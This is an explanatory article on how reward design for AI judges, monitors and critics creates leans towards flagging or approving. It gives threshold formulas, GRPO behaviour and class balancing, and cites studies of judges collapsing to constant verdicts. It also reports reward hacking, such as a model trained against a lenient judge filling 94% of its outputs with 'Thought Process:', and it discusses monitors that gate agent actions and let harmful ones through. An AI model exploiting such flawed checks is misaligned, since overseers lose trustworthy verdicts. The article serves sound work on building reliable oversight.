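# Keeping the reward for AI monitors and critics independent of their verdicts

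## Judges, monitors and critics, and how they are trained

AI developers increasingly train models to check the answers and actions of other models. Some ways of rewarding these checkers favor one verdict whether or not it is correct. For example, if a company trains a language model to review code changes and rewards it for each bug it reports, the model will learn to report bugs that don't exist, because it gets the same reward for an invented bug as for a real one. The designer of the reward has to make it depend on whether the verdict was right.

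Researchers have seen something close to the imagined case. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small coding model only on buggy programs. Their reward was stricter than the one above, because the model earned it for reporting a bug only if it also gave an input on which the program really failed. In a single run, the share of correct programs in a separate test set that the model called correct still fell from 80% to zero within 30 training steps. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect in three models that they rewarded when a repaired program passed its tests. When given programs with no bugs, the smallest model left 19.3% untouched, down from 30.6% before training.

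### What the checkers take in and put out

A *judge* reads a question and an answer, sometimes with a marking scheme, and scores the answer or decides whether it is acceptable. Some judges read two answers and pick the better one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call their judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* a verifier, which is a common name for a judge. It reads a mathematical proof and gives it 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from small errors or omissions, and 0 if it contains a fatal flaw.

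A *monitor* watches another model's outputs or actions and *flags* them as faulty or *approves* them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe one that OpenAI uses with its coding agent, a model that writes and runs code by itself. The agent works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, the monitor, a separate model, considers the request, the user's intent and the security policy, then allows or blocks the action. In one illustrative snapshot, the agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review, and the monitor blocked 7.

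A *critic* describes the faults it finds, with or without an overall verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that is given a question and an answer containing code. The model quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

Two other roles are variations on these. A *debate critic* argues its case before a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, a second attacks it, the first replies, and a judge decides. An *auditor*, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues use the word in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), is a monitor whose flag sends an answer on to a check that takes more resources, such as a debate. Their auditor inspects programs written by another model, and the two models are trained at the same time.

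Verdicts also differ in who or what uses them. CriticGPT's comments went to people who were rating ChatGPT's answers. People also read the comments of the code reviewer described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025, that reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. The coding agent's monitor is part of a product, so software acts on its verdict at once, and the person using the product may never see it. In the work of Shao and colleagues, the proof judge's scores are used in training, as the reward for the model that writes the proofs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate for the same purpose, with the judge's ruling as a label that could be used to train another model.

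### Training by reward

Checkers learn mostly by reinforcement learning, which is simple in outline. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the core of it as a cycle: sample several answers to each question, adjust the model so that the correct ones become likelier, and repeat. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training program compares each output with the others that the model produced for the same prompt. Output *i*, with reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, gets the weight

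*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and some variants leave out the division. Outputs with a positive weight become likelier, and those with a negative weight become less likely.

Suppose the same code reviewer is given a program without a bug and writes eight reviews, of which three report a bug and five approve. If the reward is 1 for reporting a bug and 0 for approving, the group's mean is 0.375. The three mistaken reviews score 0.625 above the mean and the five correct ones 0.375 below it, so the update makes the mistake more common. If the reward were instead 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the update would make the correct verdict more common. The designer's intentions affect the update only through the reward. As Gupta and Joshi write in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards,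 "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

Correcting a bad reward may not automatically undo the damage it has done. Once all eight reviews of the program report a bug, they all receive the same reward, so every weight is zero and the program has no further effect on training. This remains true after the designer corrects the reward, because the eight wrong reviews all receive zero and nothing pushes the model back towards approval on that program.

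Researchers describe all this in the language of motives, saying that a reward gives a model an "incentive" to flag. Agarwal and colleagues state that they mean the training signal makes the behaviour more probable. Using the word doesn't imply that the model consciously reasons about rewards. The same is true of "pays", "earns", "favours" and *reward hacking*, the usual name for raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage.

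The simplest way to score a judge or critic during training is to compare its output with a known answer. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method for judges gives a reward of 1 when the final verdict matches the item's label and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues gave partial credit, setting the reward at 1 minus the distance between the judge's score and an expert's. For a critic, the known answer may be a bug inserted on purpose, and contractors inserted most of the bugs CriticGPT was trained on. Known answers are sometimes wrong, though. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

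When no correct answer is known, human ratings can be used instead. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate several critiques of each answer, trained a second model to predict those ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. The contractors rated thoroughness and invented problems separately. Separate ratings were needed because longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

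Another model can supply the score directly. Shao and colleagues saw that their judge could earn full reward on a flawed proof by matching the expert's score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. So they added a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the flaws another model reports are real.

Finally, the score can depend on a later event, such as the programmer changing the code after reading a comment or a revised answer passing its tests. These events mostly happen after the reviewer flags something. A bug the reviewer misses gets no comment, so reactions to comments cannot reveal it.

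### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A checker can be wrong by flagging an acceptable item, which is a *false alarm*, or by approving a faulty one, which is a *miss*. The example below uses an invented reviewer who checks 100 code changes.

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 8 (false alarms) | 24 |
| **Approved** | 4 (misses) | 72 | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

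The *base rate* is the share of items that are faulty, here 20%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 24, or two thirds. *Recall* is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. A poor checker can score well on either precision or recall alone. A reviewer that flagged all 100 changes would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 20%, the same as the base rate.

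Precision also depends heavily on how rare faults are. Suppose the same reviewer moves to a project where only 10 changes in 1,000 are faulty, and it still catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. It now catches 8 faulty changes and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision drops from two thirds to about 7%.

Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors because they disagree about which verdict is the positive one. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a correct answer that the auditor flagged (a false alarm). Gupta and Joshi, and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepted (a miss). The meanings of precision and recall also change depending on which verdict is positive. When Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a recall of 0.86 to 0.93,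 they mean the share of correct answers that these checkers accept. The recall of a code reviewer usually means the share of real bugs that it finds.

### Paying for the verdict

Two verdicts and two kinds of item give four possible outcomes, and a reward assigns a number to each. The question for any such reward is when it depends on the verdict itself rather than on whether the verdict is right.

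Comparing what a verdict earns when it is right with what it earns when it is wrong shows how much of the reward is for the verdict itself. If a flag earns 1 on a faulty item and 1 on an acceptable one, the checker gets the whole reward just for flagging. If it earns 1 on a faulty item and 0.4 on an acceptable one, the checker gets 0.4 just for flagging, and only the remaining 0.6 depends on being right. Because training compares outputs with one another, this fixed part of the reward cancels out if it is the same for flagging and approving. If it differs, the checker can develop a *lean*, a tendency to give one verdict more often than the evidence warrants.

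A reward may depend on a critic's verdict through carelessness, but also because tests can't verify every verdict. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none. Tests can therefore confirm a critic's flag but not its approval, so a designer who relies on them must either reward approvals without verifying them or not reward them at all. Bottman and Oblomkov study the first option.

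The choice of training items matters as much as the reward values. In the run that used only buggy programs, reporting a bug was always the right verdict, so the model never went unrewarded for a false report. A designer who looked only at the reward for each training item would have seen that every rewarded flag was true, but the model still ended up flagging correct programs.

Any reward for a checker has to depend partly on its verdict, because the verdict is what is right or wrong. A designer who fears misses more than false alarms can penalize misses more heavily. This lowers the *flagging threshold*, the probability of a fault above which flagging brings a higher average reward than approving. Flagging on weak suspicion is a bias only if nobody chose it, and here the designer did.

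### What a lean costs

In a product, a monitor that is biased towards approval lets harmful actions through. People who rely on it may also take a clean review as a guarantee, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues raise about their own code reviewer. When the verdict is used to train another model, that model is "rewarded for being wrong" if its wrong answer passes the check (*Where the Verifier Fails*, 2026), and training will produce more answers like it. Gupta and Joshi recount a case in which a judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

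AI reviewers that are biased towards flagging problems wear people out. *ConceptRM* (2026) describes "alert fatigue" among programmers whose AI reviewers invent problems or comment on trivia. Senior developers spend their time refuting the comments, and junior ones may follow bad advice. People also stop using a noisy reviewer, and then miss the real problems it would have caught.

Unwarranted flags penalize good work during training, and this happens fairly often. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Unwarranted approval seems to do more damage, though. Egashira and colleagues trained small models with a checker of arithmetic answers that they had deliberately made faulty. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and reached about the same performance, but later. Progress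 stalled or performance collapsed when it accepted wrong answers that the models could easily learn to produce, depending on which wrong answers it accepted. These were controlled experiments on one kind of arithmetic problem, and wrongful rejection can do more harm than they found. In another study in the survey, models scored 51.8 when trained with a checker's mistaken rejections and 54.5 when those rejections were corrected.

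Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive checker when its verdicts train a code-writing model, but they want few false alarms from a reviewer whose comments people read. They advise against using one checker for both jobs, partly because a model trained too hard against the sensitive one may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

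## How the reward for each outcome decides when a monitor flags

The table below gives a letter to what a monitor earns or loses in each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Item is faulty | Item is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags** | correct flag: +*a* | false alarm: −*b* |
| **Monitor approves** | miss: −*c* | correct approval: +*d* |

The monitor usually can't be sure whether the item is faulty. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, given everything the monitor has seen. A flag earns *a* with probability *p* and loses *b* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it brings

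*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

An approval brings, on average,

(1 − *p*)*d* − *pc*.

Flagging is therefore worth more when *p*(*a* + *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*b* + *d*), which rearranges to

*p* > (*b* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the flagging threshold. The monitor's reward is *a* + *c* higher when it judges a faulty item correctly than when it judges it incorrectly, and *b* + *d* is the same difference for an acceptable item. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two sums.

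Elkan (2001) derived this formula for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, using costs where the table above has rewards. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter on how people and instruments make yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence, reaches an equivalent rule in terms of odds, under which the answer is "yes" when *p* / (1 − *p*) is at least (*b* + *d*) / (*a* + *c*).

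Training favours whichever verdict gets more reward on average for a given kind of item, so this applies even if the language model doesn't calculate *p*.

### Four rewards and their thresholds

| Reward | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | flag if a fault is more likely than not |
| Catches only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always flag |
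| Penalty for false alarms only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | never flag |
| Misses priced at nine times false alarms | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | flag if the chance of a fault is above 10% |

Rewarding plain accuracy is common in practice, sometimes with different numbers. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a model that looks for security flaws in code earns +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. All four letters are then 1, so the threshold is 2/4, the same as before. Elkan points out that the best decision stays the same if a constant is added to all four rewards or if they are all multiplied by a positive number.

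With a reward for catches only, a monitor that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault earns 0.001 on average by flagging and nothing by approving, so it does best to flag however weak its suspicion. With a penalty for false alarms only, it does best to approve everything, because only a flag can lose reward. Elkan traces such cases to a violation of the condition that a wrong label should always earn less than a right one, on both faulty and acceptable items. Here, that means *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* should both be above zero. If only one of them is, the best policy is to give every item the same label.

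The nine-to-one penalties, by contrast, make the monitor quick to flag but still give it a reason to look at the item, since approving is the better choice when the probability of a fault is below 10%. How often it flags then depends on the base rate, which affects *p* but not the threshold. Suppose 20% of items are faulty. Before the monitor looks, the odds of a fault are 1 to 4, already above the threshold of 1 to 9, so it should flag unless the evidence points towards approval. If only 1% are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the monitor needs evidence that is 11 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from an acceptable one. Landy describes airport baggage screeners as caught between these two pressures: missing a bomb is so harmful that they should search on slight suspicion, but bombs are so rare that they should hardly ever suspect one. A monitor learns the base rate from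 its training items, so a skewed training set can distort its verdicts even when the four rewards are well chosen.

### What a flat payment does to the threshold

Now suppose that every flag earns an extra *k*, right or wrong. A bonus for writing comments would do this if the monitor comments only on items it flags. A correct flag then earns *a* + *k*, and a false alarm costs *b* − *k*. In the formula, *k* cancels out of the denominator and stays in the numerator:

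new threshold = (*b* + *d* − *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

The flat reward for the verdict lowers the threshold by exactly *k* / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). This calculation is a small addition to Elkan's analysis, which doesn't treat flat rewards separately.

With plain accuracy the sum is 2, so a bonus of *k* = 0.4 per flag lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. At *k* = 1 the threshold is zero, and the monitor does best by flagging everything, even though it still earns a point for each correct approval. A bonus for approvals raises the threshold by the same rule, as does a deduction for every flag, such as the audit cost in Agarwal and colleagues' scheme.

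The effect of the extra reward for flagging depends on its size relative to the other rewards. Suppose the designer halves the reward for a correct verdict from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the extra reward at 0.4. The sum is now 1, and the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the monitor will now flag items that are 85% likely to be fine.

### When the training method discards the prices

All this assumes that training responds to how much more one verdict earns than the other. Training with standard GRPO mostly doesn't, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a reward that counts some outcomes more than others. Every output in a group concerns the same item, so a reward that depends only on the verdict takes only two values, a higher one for the right verdict and a lower one for the wrong verdict.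 The standard deviation is proportional to the gap between them, so dividing by it cancels the gap, and the weights depend only on how many outputs in the group were right.

Their algebra implies that the division fixes the threshold at one half, whatever rewards the designer chose. In a large set of items that the monitor can't tell apart, a share *p* of them faulty, training on the faulty items pushes the monitor towards flagging, and training on the acceptable ones pushes it towards approving. Without the division, the ratio of these pushes is *p*(*a* + *c*) to (1 − *p*)(*b* + *d*), and they balance when *p* equals the threshold in the formula. With the division, the ratio is *p* to 1 − *p*, so they balance when *p* is one half. The nine-to-one reward would therefore train the same monitor as a reward for plain accuracy.

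Dividing also cancels a small flat bonus for flagging, which may be welcome. It doesn't fix a reward given only for catches, because both verdicts on an acceptable item then get zero and nothing pushes towards approval. It also doesn't help if the bonus is so large that a false alarm is rewarded more than a correct approval. If the reward has further terms, for style or partial credit, it takes more than two values in a group and the cancellation is no longer exact.

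Zuo and colleagues, at Microsoft, left the division out for this reason. Their model decides whether a chatbot conversation is a suitable place for an advertisement. Its reward was 1 for either correct verdict, −1 for blocking a suitable advertisement and −2 for letting an unsuitable one through. The threshold for blocking is therefore a probability of (1 + 1) / 5, or 0.4, that the conversation is unsuitable. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from labelled examples and blocked too much. Compared with a prompted GPT-5, it let through 75% fewer unsuitable advertisements but also found 17% fewer of the suitable openings. After training with the unequal penalties, it found as many openings as GPT-5 and let through 39% fewer unsuitable advertisements. So a reward that penalized unsuitable advertisements more heavily made this model block less, because it had started out blocking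 at probabilities well below the threshold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division, since the earlier version of the model had no reinforcement learning.

### Three tests for a proposed reward

The formula suggests three quick tests of any reward design. They are simple consequences of it and don't come from Elkan or Landy.

One check is to work out what a monitor would earn if it always flagged or always approved, without looking at the items. The table below shows these rewards for 100 code changes, 20 of them faulty. It also shows the rewards for a perfect monitor and for the invented reviewer from the introduction, who caught 16 of the 20 faults and raised 8 false alarms.

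| Total reward on 100 changes | Always flags | Always approves | The reviewer | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 20 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| Catches only | 20 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Penalty for false alarms only | −80 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Misses at nine times false alarms | −80 | −180 | −44 | 0 |

Under plain accuracy, always approving earns four times as much as always flagging because most of the changes are acceptable. This gap is not a fault in the reward, since the two would earn the same at a base rate of 50%. The worrying rows are those in which a monitor that ignores the items earns as much as a perfect one. With a reward for catches only, always flagging earns the maximum of 20 while the fairly good reviewer earns 16, so training on that reward would make the reviewer worse.

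Another test is to swap "flag" with "approve" and "faulty" with "acceptable", so that *a* trades places with *d* and *b* with *c*, and check whether the reward stays the same. If it does, the threshold must be one half. Otherwise, the designer should be able to give a reason for the difference. For example, a reward given only for catches becomes a reward given only for correct approvals, which hardly anyone would propose for a monitor.

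The swap can reveal asymmetries that are easy to overlook. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) describes a model that sorts a code-analysis tool's warnings into real bugs and mistaken ones. The model earns 15 for a correct verdict and loses 15 for a wrong one. It can also ask for fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs to see if it fails. When fuzzing resolves the question and the verdict is correct, the model gets a bonus of 10 if the warning was a real bug and 8 if it was not. If those totals applied to an uncertain case, the threshold for calling a warning a real bug would be 38/78, or about 0.49. That small a bias hardly matters, and the model gets the bonus only when fuzzing has left little doubt. The difference between the bonuses might have more influence on which warnings the model sends for fuzzing, since likely bugs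 offer the larger one.

The remaining test is to calculate the threshold and compare it with the one the designer wants. Looking only at the penalties can give the wrong answer. *SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained small neural networks to recognize ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, from the behaviour of 2,000 programs. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a miss lost 2 and a false alarm lost 0.5. Because a wrong verdict also forgoes the point for a correct one, a miss scores 3 points less than a correct verdict and a false alarm 1.5 less. This ratio of 2 to 1, which the paper also notes, gives a threshold of one third. The penalties alone, with a ratio of 4 to 1, would suggest 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 with the other numbers unchanged would require raising the penalty for a miss from 2 to 5.

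Compared with rewards of +1 and −1, the milder reward values still cut the miss rate by 43% on average, while raising the false alarm rate by 0.20 percentage points. Half the programs in the experiment were ransomware. On an ordinary computer almost none are, so the increase in false alarms would matter more there. It would add 2,000 false alarms for every million harmless programs.

### What "independent of the verdict" can mean

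If the reward were literally independent of the verdict, the monitor would earn the same amount for flagging an item as for approving it. Then *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* would both be zero, the formula would become 0/0, and the monitor would learn nothing from the reward. Under GRPO, every weight would be zero, as they were when all eight reviews of the same program earned the same reward.

In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) consider a common form of training that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which model is best. So if the reward is the same for both verdicts, only the penalty affects which model is best, and that is the starting model, with any tendency it already had to favor one verdict.

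Their formula for the best model also has a consequence for rewards that do depend on being right. Applied to a monitor, it multiplies the starting odds of flagging by

exp( [*p*(*a* + *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*b* + *d*)] / β ),

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the threshold the bracket is zero and the starting odds stay as they were. Suppose the reward is plain accuracy, β is 0.1 and the chance of a fault is 60%. The multiplier is about 7.4, so a monitor that began by flagging half of such items ends up flagging 88% of them. One that began by flagging 5% of them ends up at only 28%, although flagging is the better verdict. A reward with the right threshold can thus leave part of an old lean in place, especially when the rewards are small compared with the penalty.

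A reward for correctness also has to depend on the verdict, because a monitor is correct about a faulty item only if it flags it. A designer can instead pursue one of three weaker aims.

The least demanding condition is that a verdict should earn nothing apart from its correctness. A wrong flag and a wrong approval then bring the same reward, so *b* = *c*. This removes flat payments, but the monitor can still lean toward one verdict. For example, a reward for catches only meets the condition because both kinds of error earn zero, but it leads the monitor to flag everything because a correct approval also earns zero.

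A stricter aim is to reward both kinds of correct verdict equally as well, so that *a* = *d*. With both equalities, the threshold is always one half, and the reward passes the label swap. This is a sensible default when nobody knows how harmful the two errors are, or when they are about equally harmful. The monitor won't necessarily flag half the items, or raise false alarms as often as it misses.

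One kind of error often does more harm than the other, and the designer should then penalize them unequally. Lynn and Barrett (2014) show this in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* with a simulated observer who has to tell angry faces from other faces. Half the faces are angry. A correct answer earns 10 points, a miss loses 1 and a false alarm loses 15, so the observer should answer "angry" only when the probability that the face is angry is above 25/36, or about 0.69. An observer who follows this rule is right 82% of the time and averages 7.5 points. One who aims for accuracy is right 84% of the time but averages only 7.1. If the points reflect how much harm each error does, the less accurate observer is better.

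An accidental lean toward flagging can look the same as a deliberate one. If a reward for plain accuracy also includes a stray bonus of 0.4 for each flag, a correct verdict earns 1.4 more than a wrong one on faulty items and 0.6 more on acceptable items. A designer who deliberately set penalties of 1.4 for a miss and 0.6 for a false alarm would produce the same two differences, the same threshold of 0.3 and, in GRPO, the same updates. Elkan makes the general point that a table of four costs has only one degree of freedom in how it affects decisions.

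A monitor's lean towards one verdict is legitimate if someone estimated the harm from each kind of error, worked out the threshold and chose the reward to match. Neither the numbers nor the monitor's behaviour can show whether this happened. A lean chosen this way can also be checked, and revised when the harms change. If the lean is accidental, there may be no intended threshold to compare the result against, and the actual threshold can shift whenever someone adjusts another part of the reward, as in the example where halving the reward for correctness moved it to 0.1.

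Training directly on very unequal rewards can give worse results, even when the rewards are well chosen. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In one version, the training objective gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other conditions. In the other, all conditions had equal weight during training, and the researchers adjusted the predicted probabilities afterwards to reflect the 99-to-1 preference. When both were scored by the 99-to-1 objective, the version trained with equal weights had a 7% lower loss on average over five runs. For the classifiers' final decisions, the advantage was smaller and less consistent, and it disappeared for two of the other chest conditions they tested.

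Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose what to do about them, and lopsided weights can weaken that learning even when they guide the choice correctly. These classifiers were trained on labelled images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to monitors trained by reinforcement learning, but the reasoning plausibly does. If a miss is penalized 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the monitor should flag whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.01. It then gets no extra reward for learning to distinguish a 5% chance of a fault from a 50% chance, because it should flag both. One way around this is to have the monitor report a probability and apply the penalties afterward. Elkan gave similar advice for classifiers in 2001, which was to train on the data as they are and account for the penalties when making decisions.

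## Judges rewarded for matching a correct label

A judge usually gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the item's label and 0 otherwise, so a correct flag earns as much as a correct approval. But if most training items have the same label, a judge can earn a high reward by giving that verdict every time, and training sometimes produces a judge that does this.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty. It catches 90% of the faulty items and raises false alarms on 5% of the acceptable ones. On average it correctly judges 9 faulty items and 940.5 acceptable ones, so its accuracy is 94.95%. A monitor that approves everything without looking has an accuracy of 99%, because it is correct on all 990 acceptable items. Training for accuracy would therefore favour the second monitor, even though it catches no faulty items.

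The useful monitor earns less than constant approval because its evidence is too weak for such rare faults. It is 18 times as likely to flag a faulty item as an acceptable one, but acceptable items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. A flagged item therefore has only about a 15% chance of being faulty, which is below the threshold of one half, so approval is the better verdict. Under this reward, a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and a designer who believed that would be right to remove the monitor. If more than about 5% of the items were faulty, the same monitor would earn more than constant approval.

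### Two judges that came to reject everything

Constant answers have appeared in real training runs. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a method called Mirror-Critique to train a judge of solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained a model to solve the problems and kept the solutions it produced during training. A small language model that could see the correct answers then wrote a critique of each solution, ending with a verdict of "True" or "False" on the solution's final answer. The researchers discarded critiques with wrong verdicts and trained the judge to imitate the rest. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its own verdict was correct and 0 otherwise, whatever reasons it gave.

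In the experiment that shows the problem, about 75% of the solutions in the critique data were wrong, and the judge quickly moved towards calling every solution false. A judge that does this earns an average reward of 0.75 without reading the solutions. To earn more, a judge that recognized 80% of the wrong solutions would also have to accept more than 60% of the right ones. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, although every verdict that earned a reward was correct.

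They solved the problem by sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. Training was then fairly stable, and the judge's reward rose together with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The trained judge could also tell right solutions from wrong ones. When it weighted the votes among 16 candidate answers, a solver with 1.5 billion parameters got 58.2% of the test problems right, compared with 55.7% for a plain majority vote and 55.5% for a judge that had only imitated critiques, without reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter solver, which scored 63.0%, compared with 61.8% for the majority vote and 62.2% for the imitation-only judge. For the reinforcement learning, the researchers also kept only problems with a success rate below 60%, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

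*RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes the same collapse in a judge trained alongside the model whose solutions it checked. Early in training, the model got most problems wrong, so "incorrect" was usually the right verdict, and the judge soon gave it every time. The researchers call this "a trivial but locally stable solution".

Both judges ended up rejecting everything because their training items were mostly faulty. A monitor trained on mostly acceptable work would have an incentive to approve everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a collapse into approval, but the cause there was using one model to both write and grade the answers.

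### Why the collapse sustains itself

Training does not correct a fully collapsed judge, for the same reason that the eight identical reviews in the introduction produced no update. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 verdicts for each solution, and if all 16 were "False" for a correct solution, their judge would learn nothing from them.

A judge that is collapsing to a single verdict still occasionally gives the other one. The table shows how often a group would contain at least one of these rarer verdicts, for groups of 16 and for the groups of 5 used in *RL Tango*.

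| Chance that a single output says "correct" | Groups of 16 with at least one | Groups of 5 with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 41% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

These rare approvals don't necessarily reverse the collapse. If the judge no longer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones and 75% are wrong, three out of four of its approvals will be mistakes, so training will penalize approval more often than reward it. To recover, the judge would have to approve right solutions more readily than wrong ones, but it now produces few examples from which to learn the difference. Balancing the data before the collapse is therefore safer than trying to rescue the judge afterwards.

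Another protection is to reward something that still varies when the verdicts agree. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that compares two answers and scores each for helpfulness. In 78% of the groups of sampled outputs, every output chose the same answer. Some of that agreement may reflect easy comparisons, but the judge would have learned nothing from those groups if only its verdicts had been rewarded. The designers therefore also penalized scores that were far from the reference scores, so two outputs that choose the same answer can still earn different rewards.

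### Balancing the two classes, and its price

The most direct remedy is to sample as many faulty items as acceptable ones. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) does this in training a judge of scientific answers, to stop the model from relying on how common each label is instead of reasoning about the answer. *CoVerRL* (2026) gives a theoretical justification, which is easy to see for one right and one wrong solution to the same question. Let *u* be the chance that the judge approves the right solution and *v* the chance that it approves the wrong one. Its average reward over the two is

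½[*u* + (1 − *v*)] = ½ + (*u* − *v*)/2.

Approving everything more often raises *u* and *v* together and gains nothing. The reward rises only if the judge separates the two solutions.

Pairing solutions to the same question also stops a judge from doing well by estimating how hard the question is and ignoring the solution. This shortcut can work even when the training set has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions overall, if the easy questions have mostly right solutions and the hard questions have mostly wrong ones.

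Designers can also keep all the data and give more weight to the rarer class. *RL Tango* multiplies each update by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items in its class. It does this after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't cancel the weighting. The square root removes only part of the imbalance. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each right solution gets three times the weight of a wrong one, which reduces the imbalance from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. A judge with no evidence would still do best by rejecting everything, but much weaker evidence would be enough to make approval worthwhile. Balancing the classes fully would require weights inversely proportional to the number of items in each class.

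Balancing the training classes changes what the judge's verdicts mean in use. With equal classes, the best policy is to flag an item when the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty item than from an acceptable one. Suppose the monitor then moves to a product where 1 item in 100 is faulty. When the evidence favours neither side, the chance of a fault equals the base rate of 1%. So a monitor trained at 1:1 to flag at a probability of one half now flags at about 1%. It acts as if a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, although the designer may have balanced the classes only to prevent a collapse.

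The monitor in the first example shows both effects. On a balanced set it would be 92.5% accurate and a constant answer only 50%, so training would no longer favour the constant answer. But on the original 1,000 items it would still raise 49.5 false alarms for every 9 faults it caught, so 85% of its flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if someone can check the flags easily, but probably not if each flag stops a programmer's work.

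A designer can balance the training data and then choose rewards that give the desired threshold in use. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 10% and a base rate of 1%, the monitor needed evidence 11 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from an acceptable one. On the balanced training set, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong verdict should therefore be 11 times as large for acceptable items as for faulty ones. The example monitor's flags meet this standard because they are 18 times as likely for a faulty item as for an acceptable one. A threshold of 50% in use would require a ratio of 99, and approving everything would again earn more than this monitor does. With standard GRPO, the designer would have to leave out the division by the standard deviation or apply the reward ratio after it.

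### Measures that expose a constant answer

Accuracy can also hide a collapse from the people who monitor training. Several other measures make it visible. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of acceptable items approved. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, however rare each one is. The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts and labels go together. With *C* catches, *A* correct approvals, *F* false alarms and *M* misses, it is

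(*CA* − *FM*) / √[(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)(*A* + *F*)(*A* + *M*)].

A constant verdict makes this 0/0, which by convention counts as zero.

| On the 1,000 items | The monitor | Always approves | Always flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

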